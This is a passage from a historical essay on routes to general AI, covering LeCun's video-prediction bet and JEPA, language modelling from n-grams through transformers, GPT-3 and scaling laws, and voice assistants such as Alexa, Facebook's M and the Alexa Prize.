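The calculation assumes that a learner needs roughly one constraint per connection, which is doubtful because genes determine some of the brain's structure in advance. But even if Hinton's figure is a thousand times too high, the learner would still need 100 constraints a second, far more than labels could supply. The calculation therefore supports learning from a large supply of unlabelled data, but the case for video in particular is weaker, because text is also unlabelled.

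Text ranks low on LeCun's scale of bits per trial. Choosing the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives at most 16 bits, hardly more than an image label. But nobody has to label text, so a model can learn from a huge number of these choices. In a seminar at New York University, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun (2025) put the training text of a language model at 3 × 10¹³ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ranking kinds of data by bits per trial would have favored video over text, although text worked first.

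Reinforcement-learning researchers disputed LeCun's cake analogy for a different reason. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), DeepMind's researchers responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed the picture at NIPS in 2017 and described a way to learn from failure, in which the training procedure treats whatever the agent achieved as if it had been the goal. The agent gets more feedback from each attempt, though it still has to make the attempts.

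### Why predicted video came out blurred

In the abstract of his NIPS talk, *Predictive Learning*, LeCun identifies the world's being only partly predictable as the main technical difficulty. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) had shown how this affects a network that predicts video in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*.

Suppose a pixel in the next frame is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and training minimises the squared error. If the network predicts white, it is right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its expected squared error is 0.5. If it predicts grey (0.5), it is always off by 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. Training therefore favours grey, even though the pixel will never be grey. Similarly, if a person in the video might step left or right, the frame with the lowest expected error shows a faint image of the person in both places.

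Mathieu and colleagues gave networks four frames of video and measured how closely they predicted the moving parts of the next two. On a scale where higher is better, the network trained on squared error scored 27.6 for the first predicted frame and 22.5 for the second. Repeating the last given frame scored 28.6 and 26.3.

Words don't have this problem. LeCun and his colleague Ishan Misra explained the difference in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), using the sentence "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna." A vocabulary is finite, so the network can give every word w a score, s, and convert the scores into probabilities:

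p(w) = exp(s_w) / Σ exp(s_v)

The sum runs over all words v in the vocabulary. Training then reduces −log p for the word that was actually there. If the first blank is "lion" half the time and "cheetah" half the time, the network's best prediction is 50% for each, which accurately represents the uncertainty. Averaging a picture of a lion with a picture of a cheetah, however, produces an image that matches no animal. The method used for words can't be applied directly to video, because nobody can list every possible frame and give each a probability.

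Language models avoid having to list every possible page of text by choosing one word at a time, based on the words before it. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues tried something similar with video in 2014. They sorted small patches of video into a fixed set of clusters, which served as a vocabulary, and predicted which cluster would come next. But they averaged 64 overlapping predictions to keep the picture from looking like a grid of blocks, and this made it blurry again.

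### The bet on adversarial networks

LeCun's favoured remedy was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in 2014. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces the next frame. The discriminator receives the earlier frames followed by either the real next frame or the generated one, and learns to tell which it was given. Training adjusts the generator's weights to make the discriminator more likely to be wrong. Real videos don't contain blurred averages of possible futures, so the discriminator can easily spot one, and the generator does better by producing a single sharp future.

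Mathieu and colleagues raised the scores to 32.0 and 28.9 by combining this method with an extra penalty for misplaced edges and some further training on videos like those in the test. These scores were clearly better than those from squared error, but only slightly better than the 31.6 and 28.2 from a conventional technique that estimates how each pixel is moving and continues the motion.

On a slide in *A Path to AI*, LeCun called adversarial training "the key to predicting under uncertainty", though he admitted that video prediction was far from solved. He used the slide again in an October 2019 talk, *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (LeCun, 2019), this time with a question mark at the end of its title. In that talk he rated filling in blanks as "works great" for language and "so-so" for images. He and Misra later explained that adversarial training had disappointed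 because a generative adversarial network (GAN) learns from examples of bad pictures, and a picture can be wrong in more ways than any set of examples can cover.

LeCun's forecast was therefore right about the kind of learning and wrong, so far, about the data and the tool. Developers now put most of a model's training into prediction and add labelled examples and rewards afterwards, as in his cake analogy. He also deserves some credit for text, which the NIPS abstract lists beside images and videos. He had reasons to put text first, since he knew that partial predictability was the main obstacle and the *Nature* review had already described networks that predicted the next word, but nobody knew in 2016 how much a network could learn about the world from text alone.

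### Prediction without pixels

LeCun kept the bet on video but gave up predicting pixels. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder turns a video clip, x, into a list of numbers, s_x, and turns what comes next, y, into another list, s_y. A second network, the predictor, takes s_x and any action, a, and estimates s_y. Training reduces the distance between the estimate and s_y:

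D(s_y, Pred(s_x, a))

Because no part of the system has to generate the next frame, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. For a street scene, it might keep the position of a car and drop the fluttering of the leaves behind it.

During this training, the encoder can learn to produce the same numbers for every clip, which makes the prediction perfect but the numbers useless. Researchers call this collapse. One way to prevent it is to penalise the encoder when its numbers vary too little from clip to clip or repeat one another's information. Another is to compute s_y with a slowly changing copy of the encoder. LeCun acknowledged in 2025 that researchers didn't fully understand why this second method works.

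The best-known result is Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025). According to the survey *World Models* (2026), Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then used 62 hours of video from robots to teach it the effects of actions. To move a robot arm, the system predicts the results of different sequences of actions and looks for one whose result is close to the encoded picture of the goal. Arms in unfamiliar settings could grasp and move objects without rewards or training on the task, though people had to supply intermediate goals. Sixty-two hours is far less than the practice that game-playing agents needed, which is good evidence for LeCun's claim that most learning comes from prediction.

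Progress since then has been mostly in speed. *UniJEPA* (2026) reports a planning success rate of 71.2% for V-JEPA 2 and 75.8% for the new UniJEPA model, which plans over five times as fast. LeCun's choice of what to predict also has some support. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of such systems, cites a study in which training a video model to predict, rather than to reconstruct, made its internal numbers useful for choosing actions.

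### Video generators

Work on pixel prediction continued, however. One of LeCun's slides in September 2025 was titled "Generative Architectures DO NOT Work for Images and video". That same month, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) reported tests of Google's Veo 3, which turns a written request into an eight-second, 192-frame clip. Veo 3 could do visual tasks it had not been specifically trained for, such as outlining objects and finding a path through a maze. But a language model rewrites each request before the video generator receives it, and the language model probably found the solution for some tasks. By September 2026, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) could generate up to a minute of high-resolution video while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions.

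Most current video generators use diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise from pictures a little at a time. To generate a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it gradually until a sharp picture remains. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so the generator can produce one plausible future without listing the others or averaging them. In 2021, LeCun and Misra saw no good way to do this.

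His slide was wrong if "work" means producing convincing video. He also objected, more narrowly, that a generator has to predict every detail, even those that don't matter to a decision. That objection may still be right for robots, since a clip can look convincing and get the physics wrong.

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun left Meta after 12 years and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build world models, which predict how the world will change in response to an action. Its first funding round reportedly raised $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In 2025, LeCun advised students interested in human-level AI not to work on language models.

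One of his arguments concerns errors. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

By LeCun's formula, a model that makes one error per thousand tokens would get a 10,000-token answer right about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun called this unfixable without a major redesign. But the formula doesn't account for a model noticing and correcting its mistakes. Models trained on checkable answers learned to do this while still writing one token after another. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, reports that LeCun now notes that AI can prove mathematical theorems. Long proofs would be nearly impossible if errors built up as his formula assumes.

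LeCun also compares a language model with a small child. At 3 bytes per token, the model's training text comes to 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerves, which carry about 2 million bytes a second. The arithmetic is correct, but bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. Most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, whereas people usually write things down because someone else doesn't know them. Children born blind also acquire common sense, without any of the visual data he counts.

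LeCun's best evidence is what machines still can't do. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, quotes him in Seoul in October 2026 saying that no robot could match a 10-year-old at tasks the child had never trained for. He concluded that understanding language "turns out to be easy" but understanding the real world does not. In 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he says more dismissively that current AI replays knowledge people have accumulated, though he makes an exception for mathematics and software.

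The reply is that predicting text well requires knowledge of the world the text describes. LeCun and Misra made this point themselves in 2021. To complete the sentence about the savanna, they wrote, a system must learn that lions and cheetahs chase antelope there, and that cats chase mice in the kitchen. Similarly, if Mike opens his bag on the train two pages later, a model that has kept track of the bag will predict the text better than one that hasn't, so training favours keeping track. OpenAI argued in 2016 that a network too small to store its training pictures has to learn the regularities in them, and the same argument applies to text.

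This reply is convincing for facts that affect what people write. It is much less convincing for things like how hard to grip a wet glass, which people learn by touch and seldom describe. In 2026, AI systems can prove theorems but robots are clumsy, which fits this distinction better than it fits the view that language models understand nothing about the world.

The two approaches are starting to merge. Meta's researchers connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model so it could answer questions about videos. In October 2026, Quentin Garrido of AMI Labs proposed that robots should combine a world model with a vision-language-action model, a type of robot controller usually built on a language model, as 김 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*. He cited research in which robots succeeded at 70% of tasks. AMI Labs has no product yet. In September one of its vice-presidents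 said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

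## Language modelling

In June 2016 OpenAI expected that AI would need new learning algorithms to hold a conversation and follow complex instructions. The systems that now do both grew out of language modelling. Speech engineers had used this technique for decades, but few people in 2016 saw it as a route to general AI.

### What language models were for

A language model estimates how probable a piece of text is. Speech recognition shows why that is useful. The data-compression researcher Matt Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009), gives the example of "recognize speech", which sounds almost the same as "reckon eyes peach". A program that receives a sound, x, therefore looks for the words, s, that maximise

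P(x | s) × P(s)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound. The second comes from the language model and measures how likely someone is to say those words. Translation programs likewise used language models to pick the most natural of several candidate sentences.

To calculate P(s), the model splits the text into tokens and predicts each one from those before it. In logarithms, the predictions add up:

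log P(w₁ … w_N) = Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights to make this sum as large as possible on real text. Researchers usually report the result as perplexity, for which lower is better:

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words of a test sentence, the product of those probabilities is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. A model that assigned equal probability to four possible words each time would have the same perplexity.

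For years the standard language model was a table of counts. A 5-gram model records only how often each word has followed the previous four. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) introduced a test on which a 5-gram model had a perplexity of 67.6. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) noted that a better language model often, though not always, made a speech recogniser or translator more accurate.

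### Word vectors, translation and conversation

Text prediction also gave other programs a better starting point. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained a small network to predict the words near a given word, then kept only the list of numbers, or vector, that it had learned for each word. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". They tested several sets of vectors on almost 20,000 such analogies. On questions about things like capitals and currencies, the best set gave the right answer 55% of the time, compared with 9% for vectors from an earlier language model.

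Mikolov and colleagues had in mind uses in translation, search and question answering. A second paper that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), describes a basic limit of word vectors: they ignore word order. Combining "Air" and "Canada" also doesn't give the meaning of "Air Canada".

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, adapted a language model to translate English into French. They used recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and update a fixed-size list of numbers that serves as memory. One network processed the English sentence, and a second started from the resulting 8,000 numbers and predicted the French sentence word by word. Five such systems together scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations,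 against 33.3 for an established system that translated phrase by phrase. Sutskever and colleagues remarked that answering a question also involves turning one sequence of words into another, but they tested only translation.

A year later, *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) applied the method to conversation. Vinyals and Le trained a network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles to predict the next line. The network's perplexity was 17, compared with 28 for a 5-gram model. It correctly answered that cats have four legs and no wings, but it also answered that spiders have three legs and that ten minus two is seventy-two. When asked about its job, it answered "lawyer" or "doctor" depending on how the question was worded.

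Vinyals and Le did not expect more of the same training to fix this. They called next-step prediction the "wrong objective function" for dialogue, because people talk to exchange information and achieve longer-term aims. They also thought a model trained this way would obviously lack general knowledge of the world. Later models acquired most of that knowledge by training on the same objective with far more text.

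The largest language models of the period came from Google. Jozefowicz and colleagues there cut the best perplexity for a single model on the One Billion Word test from 51.3 to 30.0, after three weeks of training on 32 graphics chips. Their best models were the largest that would fit in a chip's memory, and they titled one passage "Size Matters". They called language modelling "crucial towards language understanding" but said nothing about general intelligence.

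Their test would have hidden some of the evidence for such a claim, because its makers had shuffled the sentences. A model could learn how individual sentences work, but not how an argument or a story continues from one sentence to the next.

### The sentiment neuron

In a March 2017 tweet that Irpan quotes as typical of the time, the researcher Richard Socher advised people to spend a week labelling data instead of a month on an unsupervised method. Four weeks later OpenAI published a strong counter-example, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network for a month to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews.

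One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled any review as good or bad. That unit alone sorted film reviews with 92.3% accuracy. When the researchers fixed it at its positive or negative extreme, the network wrote correspondingly happy or angry reviews. A simple classifier using all the units reached 91.8% on a standard sentiment test, above the previous record of 90.2%. It needed only 11 labelled examples to match an older system trained on 6,920.

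The likely explanation is that a reviewer's opinion affects which words come next, so a network that keeps track of it predicts better. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes this as a general property of certain large networks and suggests that training large next-step predictors on a lot of data "may be a good approach" to learning useful representations. It also recommends trying video.

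There was also contrary evidence. On a large set of Yelp reviews, increasing the labelled examples ten-thousandfold improved the network's accuracy by little more than 1%, and a simple method that counted short phrases did slightly better than the network. The network also did badly at comparing sentences unlike product reviews, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". Radford and colleagues proposed larger models and a wider mix of text. Those turned out to be the right remedies, but in April 2017 the results were equally compatible with the method having already reached its limits.

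### The transformer

A recurrent network processes one word at a time, so reading 1,000 words takes 1,000 consecutive steps, however many chips are available. Any information about the first word that matters later has to survive 999 updates of the network's memory. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017) replaced this process with the transformer, a network in which every word can draw directly on any other.

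For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The softmax function, the same formula that turns a language model's word scores into probabilities, turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. The token's new representation is the average of all the values, weighted by those shares. For a whole text at once, this is

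Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the number of entries in a key. In LeCun's sentence about the trophy and the suitcase, the query for "it" can match the key for "trophy" however many words separate them. The division by √d keeps training stable. If the entries are independent and have a variance of 1, the score has a variance of d, so longer lists produce more extreme scores. Softmax would then give almost the whole share to one token, and small changes in the weights would make almost no difference to the result.

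A transformer does several of these calculations in parallel, then repeats the process in further layers. A mask in the half of the network that produces the output prevents each position from using later tokens. The network can therefore be trained to predict every next token in a passage at the same time, which suits graphics chips very well. However, the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the text's length.

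The transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on translation from English to German. The best previous system scored 26.4 and took over three times as much computing to train. Vaswani and colleagues planned to apply the transformer to other tasks and to images, audio and video. They trained their translator on 4.5 million sentences paired with human translations, so their results give no evidence about what a transformer could learn by predicting raw text.

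### Early advocates of text prediction

A few people outside the large laboratories had been making the case for text for years. Mahoney, in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), observed that completing "Roses are" takes the same kind of knowledge as answering the question "What are roses?" His later essay gives the full argument. Suppose a machine knows the probability P of every string of text that people might produce. It can then answer any question, q, by choosing each answer, a, with probability

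P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

If a language model's probabilities match people's, its answers will have the same distribution as theirs, so a judge in a Turing test could not tell them apart. Compression can measure progress. A program that assigns a text probability P can store it in about log₂(1/P) bits, so better predictors produce smaller files.

Since 2006 the Hutter Prize has paid people to compress a sample of Wikipedia, now 1 gigabyte long. Its question-and-answer page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, illustrates the connection between compression and knowledge using an encyclopaedia entry with 12 words missing. A reader can restore some of them by matching patterns, but filling in "two" before a list of two types requires understanding counting, and other words require knowledge of web documents.

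Mahoney's argument is sound, but it concerns a perfect predictor and does not show what a merely good one can do. The current record, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, is about 110 megabytes. That is 0.88 bits per character, less than the roughly 1 bit that Mahoney estimated for English, partly because Wikipedia's formatting tags are easy to predict. Yet the winning compressors cannot hold a conversation, so a good average score evidently does not measure much of what conversation requires.

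The advocates also underestimated how much training text would be needed. In *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, a progress note on his doctorate, Mahoney wrote that "the AI problem is close to being solved" and would take about 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters of training text. GPT-3 trained on more than 10¹² characters. Mahoney chose a gigabyte for his benchmark partly because a person processes about that much language in a lifetime. He argued against using more because a program could then count phrases instead of learning grammar and meaning.

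The Hutter Prize scores entries on the combined size of the program and the compressed file, so that entrants can't hide the text in the program. A network that saves 0.1 bits per character on a gigabyte of text shrinks the compressed file by 12.5 megabytes, so it improves the score only if its weights take up less than that. The weights of GPT-2, from 2019, take up about 3 gigabytes. Entrants can leave out the weights by submitting an untrained network that learns as it compresses, but large transformers are too slow to do this within the time limit. The essayist Gwern concludes in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years.

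### Recollections and documents

Since GPT-3, more people have remembered expecting text prediction to work. In March 2023 Sutskever told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that OpenAI had explored from its early days the idea that predicting the next thing is all you need. The sentiment paper confirms that OpenAI was exploring this idea. But in internal documents from June and July 2017, written after the paper's result, OpenAI named self-play and competition between agents as the route to AGI. The documents support a weaker version of Sutskever's recollection, that prediction was one of several promising lines of work.

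The Hutter Prize's current page describes the prize's purpose as encouraging better compressors "as a path to AGI". In 2009 Mahoney described the aim of the prize and his own benchmark more modestly, as encouraging research on natural language. He answered "That is not known" to the question of whether the benchmark would lead to AI.

Gwern, later one of the best-known advocates of larger models, did not foresee the outcome either. In a draft for his 2019 newsletter, *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, he dismissed the idea that anyone could get AGI by running a 2016 character-predicting network on a million graphics chips. He expected further changes to the networks, combined with deep reinforcement learning. This was a good forecast, since the transformer was such a change and reinforcement learning did return, but he did not forecast progress from training larger models to predict text.

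Gwern also suggests why the evidence came so late. A very general method does worse than hand-designed rivals when computing power is scarce, so it attracts little funding and nobody runs the large experiment that would show its strength. The Yelp result fits this account well.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI combined the sentiment neuron's training objective with the transformer's decoder, the half that generates text, and called the result GPT, for generative pre-trained transformer. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le had shown in 2015 that training a recurrent network on raw text first made it better at classifying text. The next two GPT models were each larger than the one before and needed less help with new tasks.

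| Model | Weights | Training text | How people gave it a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (June 2018) | 117 million | About 7,000 unpublished books | More training, on labelled examples of the task |
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | A text that the answer would naturally follow |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web | A description of the task, often with a few examples |

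GPT-1 beat the best published results on 9 of 12 language tasks, but needed a separately adapted copy for each. OpenAI found that GPT-2 could do some tasks without being adapted. For example, when an article is followed by "TL;DR:", which people on the internet write before a short summary, the most likely continuation is a summary. GPT-2 also set records on seven of eight language-modelling tests without training on any of them. The exception was the One Billion Word test, in which the sentences are shuffled.

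Few-shot prompting extends this technique by putting examples in the prompt. A user writes "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, milk:" and the model continues with "lait", without any change to its weights. Web pages are full of lists, glossaries and worked exercises, and a model can predict the rest of a list much better if it infers the rule from the first few entries. Training on ordinary text therefore rewards a simple form of learning from examples, which researchers working on game-playing agents had hoped to produce by training them on thousands of games.

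The transformer made a difference here because few-shot prompting depends on predicting the later tokens of a passage well. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that recurrent networks predicted early tokens about as well as transformers but fell behind on later ones.

### Scaling laws

The same paper gave OpenAI a reason to pay for a much larger model. The loss, L, is the average of −ln p over all tokens, or the natural logarithm of perplexity. When data and training time were not the limit, it fell with the number of weights, N, according to

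L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times as many weights multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84. Similar laws held for the amount of data and computing, in some cases over a more than ten-millionfold range. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had already published power laws for language, images and speech in December 2017, so part of this evidence was available by the end of the period.

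The scaling laws disagreed on how much text a larger model needs. When Irpan compared them in 2020, his reading of the Baidu results implied that a language model with ten times the weights should have about 25 times the data, while Kaplan's formula implied only 5.5 times. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that it should have about ten times the data. The study's model, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, beat an earlier one that had four times as many weights but less than a quarter of the text. Irpan wrote in 2024 that the correction had done more to make models cheaper to run than to make them more capable.

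A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not what the model can do at that loss. Given a few examples, GPT-3 always added two-digit numbers correctly, while a version with 13 billion weights, trained on the same text, got about half of them right. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) gives a plausible reason why such abilities appear late. Facts and phrases help with prediction all the time, so a model learns them first. Reasoning changes the next token only occasionally, so the model learns it when little else is left that would improve its predictions.

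Many researchers were unimpressed even then. Gwern recalls that the GPT-3 paper appeared to "no fanfare and much scoffing" about the cost of its moderate gains on standard tests. Opinion changed over the following months as people tried the model. Irpan, who had expected a shortage of human labels to hold the field back, shortened his forecast for AGI that summer.

Irpan still thought it would be very hard to make a next-token predictor act on a user's intentions. In 2024 he considered this his main mistake. Developers had trained models with the same objective on examples of instructions followed by good responses, which was enough to make a model behave as if it shared the user's aim. Training on human preferences then improved the responses further.

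### Mathematics, code and science in late 2026

By late 2026 the successors to these models could prove new theorems, write large programs and do calculations for scientific research. LeCun criticises current AI for repeating what people already know, but he makes an exception for mathematics and software.

### Why text won

The internet already held more text than anyone could use, and a model could learn from pages that nobody had checked or labelled. Video was plentiful too, but it takes far more computing to process. Text also holds a lot of knowledge for its length, and people often write down the steps that led to a conclusion, as in proofs, repair manuals and arguments on forums.

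Text also gave every task the same form. OpenAI's Universe had tried to do this with pixels and key presses, which let an agent attempt anything but did not specify the task. Text can state the task, give examples and contain the answer. Computer programs are text too, so a language model can operate other software by writing code.

All of these advantages existed in 2013, but the field lacked a network that could use long passages and the money to train it at a large scale. The historical record is not enough to tell how far language modelling would have got without the transformer. As of December 2026, it has led further toward general AI than any other pathway that forecasters named in the period, though other methods now contribute to its results and may yet overtake it.

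### Remaining objections

A model trained to predict what people write could in theory do better than those people, contrary to an old objection, because predicting the last line of a calculation may take work that the writer left off the page. Models have since proved new theorems, which is more direct evidence that they can do better. But those models were also trained with rewards for correct answers, so their proofs do not show that text prediction alone would have been enough.

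The supply of text is a more practical worry. Irpan wrote in 2024 that laboratories were already trying to train on everything on the internet, and he expected models to generate more and more of their own training data. This works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. What would replace human text is less clear in history, law or management, where a model's mistakes can pass unnoticed into the next model.

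Another objection is that models don't learn on the job. An employee remembers last month's mistakes, but a model loses what it picked up from a prompt when the text ends. Models can keep notes and reread them, which helps but is a poor substitute for practice. Gwern predicted in 2022 that continual learning would come naturally with larger models. In a later note, Gwern maintained that research supported the forecast but acknowledged that developers were not yet using continual learning.

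## Voice assistants and chatbots

In the 2010s, most people used language models only as a hidden part of the speech recognition in voice assistants. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, Microsoft released Cortana and Amazon released Alexa in 2014, and Google Assistant followed in 2016. Many people in the industry expected these products to become the main way of using a computer, and a few expected them to lead to general AI.

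### What companies expected

Technology companies forecast that conversation would replace apps. In March 2016, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told developers that "bots are the new apps." In April, Sundar Pichai of Google wrote to shareholders that the idea of a device would fade away and the computer would become an intelligent assistant. The same month, Facebook opened its chat app, Messenger, to other companies' bots, and Mark Zuckerberg promised that customers could order flowers by message and never phone the shop again. Messenger had 100,000 bots within a year.

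The stronger claim, about general AI, was that an assistant with millions of users would collect the data, and have to learn the skills, that general intelligence needs. Companies seldom stated this directly. One of the clearest statements came late, in June 2022, when Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, argued at an Amazon conference that such assistants were the most practical route to "generalizable intelligence", by which he meant AI that learns many tasks with little human help.

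Facebook had tried something similar in 2015 with an assistant called M. Wired's *Facebook Launches M, Its Bold Answer to Siri and Cortana* (2015) explained that Siri and Cortana served many people but could do few tasks, while start-ups that employed people to answer requests could do nearly anything, but only for a few customers. M was meant to overcome both limits by combining the two approaches. In the announcement, reprinted in iClarified's *Facebook Unveils Siri Competitor 'M' That Lives Inside Messenger* (2015), Facebook's David Marcus described M as AI "trained and supervised by people" that could buy things, send gifts, and book restaurants and travel. Facebook could not provide human help to all 700 million Messenger users, so, according to Fortune (2015), it planned to train the software on users' requests and the staff's answers.

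Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told The Verge in March 2016 that most of the assistants companies were building became useless once a user strayed from the preprogrammed templates. He expected that systems able to learn would bring subtle improvements within two or three years and a big change in perhaps five years or more.

### How an assistant booked a table

The templates are easiest to see in a single request. Suppose a user says, "Book a table for four at seven."

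1. A speech recogniser turns the sound into words. Its language model makes "for four" more probable than "four for", which sounds the same.
2. A classifier compares the words with a list of intents, the jobs that engineers have prepared. It might give a probability of 0.93 to booking a restaurant and 0.04 to setting an alarm, because people also set alarms "at seven". If no intent scores high enough, the assistant apologises.
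3. A second model looks for the details that this intent requires, called slots. It chooses the most probable label for each word, given the whole sentence:

| book | a | table | for | four | at | seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | – | party size | – | time |

4. Hand-written rules convert "seven" to 19:00 and find that one slot, the restaurant, is empty. They trigger a stock question: "Which restaurant?"
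5. Code written for this intent sends the restaurant, the party size and the time to a booking service.
6. The assistant fills in a scripted reply, "I've booked a table for [party size] at [time]", and a speech synthesiser reads it out.

Only the first three steps and the voice at the end relied much on machine learning. Errors also compounded. If each of the first three steps is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only about 86% of the time (0.95³).

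The user might then add, "Make it eight if my sister's train is late." The assistant has no intent for changing a booking, no way to represent a condition, and no link between restaurants and trains. To handle the request, an engineer has to define the new intent, write or collect sample phrases for it, list its slots, connect the train service, and script the replies. None of this work helps with an unrelated request, such as one about a dentist appointment.

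Amazon let outside developers build features for Alexa, called "skills", and by 2019 they had built more than 100,000. Users had to remember the names of many of them. Combining skills was harder still, since even 100 skills make 4,950 possible pairs. Viv, a start-up from some of Siri's creators, tried to automate this step. Developers would describe what information each service needed and returned, and Viv's software would write a short program that chained services together for each request. This reduced the work of combining services, but people still had to describe every service by hand. In May 2016 Viv answered a question about whether the weather near the Golden Gate Bridge would be warmer than 70 degrees after 5 pm two days later. Samsung bought the company that October and used the technology in its assistant, Bixby.

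### What the usage data lacked

Heavy use supplied recordings of misheard words, which improved the assistants' recognisers, and examples of unusual phrasing, which improved their classifiers. But when a request matched no intent, the record contained only the user's words and an apology, with no example of a good response. Users soon learned what worked and stopped asking for anything else. Business Insider reported in November 2022 that Alexa had reached a billion interactions a week, most of them trivial commands such as playing music or asking about the weather. Large numbers of song requests can improve a system's handling of accents and song titles, but they are of very little use for improving anything else.

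M's staff could supply the missing examples, which made M a better test of the idea than Alexa. Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, reported in November 2015 that the software had learned from the staff to ask anyone ordering flowers about the budget and the address. This was progress, though only in learning which details to ask for. Meanwhile, users' requests grew harder. Alexandre Lebrun, who worked on M, recalled that people who began by asking about the weather went on to restaurants, then immigration, and eventually asked M to organise their wedding.

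The staff also made M expensive to run. In 2015 The Christian Science Monitor's *Meet M, Facebook’s new personal assistant* warned that M's costs, already well above Siri's, could soar as more people joined. Facebook first offered M to a few hundred people in the San Francisco Bay Area (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Meet M, Facebook’s personal assistant that lives inside Messenger*) and never expanded it far beyond 2,000. In April 2017 it gave all American Messenger users an automated M, which mostly suggested things like stickers and payments during chats. Opus Research (2017) called this version "dramatically scaled down".

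Facebook shut down the original M on 19 January 2018, saying it had learned "what people needed and expected of an assistant", as Business Insider's *Facebook is killing off M* reported. A source told Wired that M had never automated more than 30% of requests.

Even if 2,000 users were too few for the pathway to work, Alexa had many more, and Amazon still had to engineer each of its new abilities. Amazon had sold over 100 million devices with Alexa by January 2019 and over 500 million by 2023. The commercial forecast also looked doubtful. Amazon had priced its speakers low in the hope that people would shop through them, but only about 2% of owners were reported in 2018 to have done so that year. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's devices business, which also makes Kindles and other gadgets, had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

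### The Alexa Prize

Amazon knew that Alexa could not hold a conversation. In September 2016 it announced the Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams, with a $1 million grant for a bot that could chat coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes and earn an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The winners of the first four contests fell short:

| Year | Winner | Average rating | Average length |
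|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sounding Board, University of Washington | 3.17 | 10 min 22 s |
| 2018 | Gunrock, University of California, Davis | 3.1 | 9 min 59 s |
| 2020 | Emora, Emory University | 3.81 | 7 min 37 s |
| 2021 | Alquist, Czech Technical University | 3.28 | 14 min 14 s |

Judges changed from year to year, so small differences mean little, but results did not climb steadily toward the target. The contest gave teams a stream of conversations with Alexa's customers, which academic researchers rarely have. They used it mainly to improve designs that relied heavily on hand-built dialogues. Sounding Board, for example, steered people toward topics for which it had gathered news and facts. In 2021, Alquist's team added a generative language model to respond to remarks that their written dialogues did not cover. Amazon ran the chat contest for the last time in 2022 and 2023, and nobody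 won the grant.

### Assistants built on a general model

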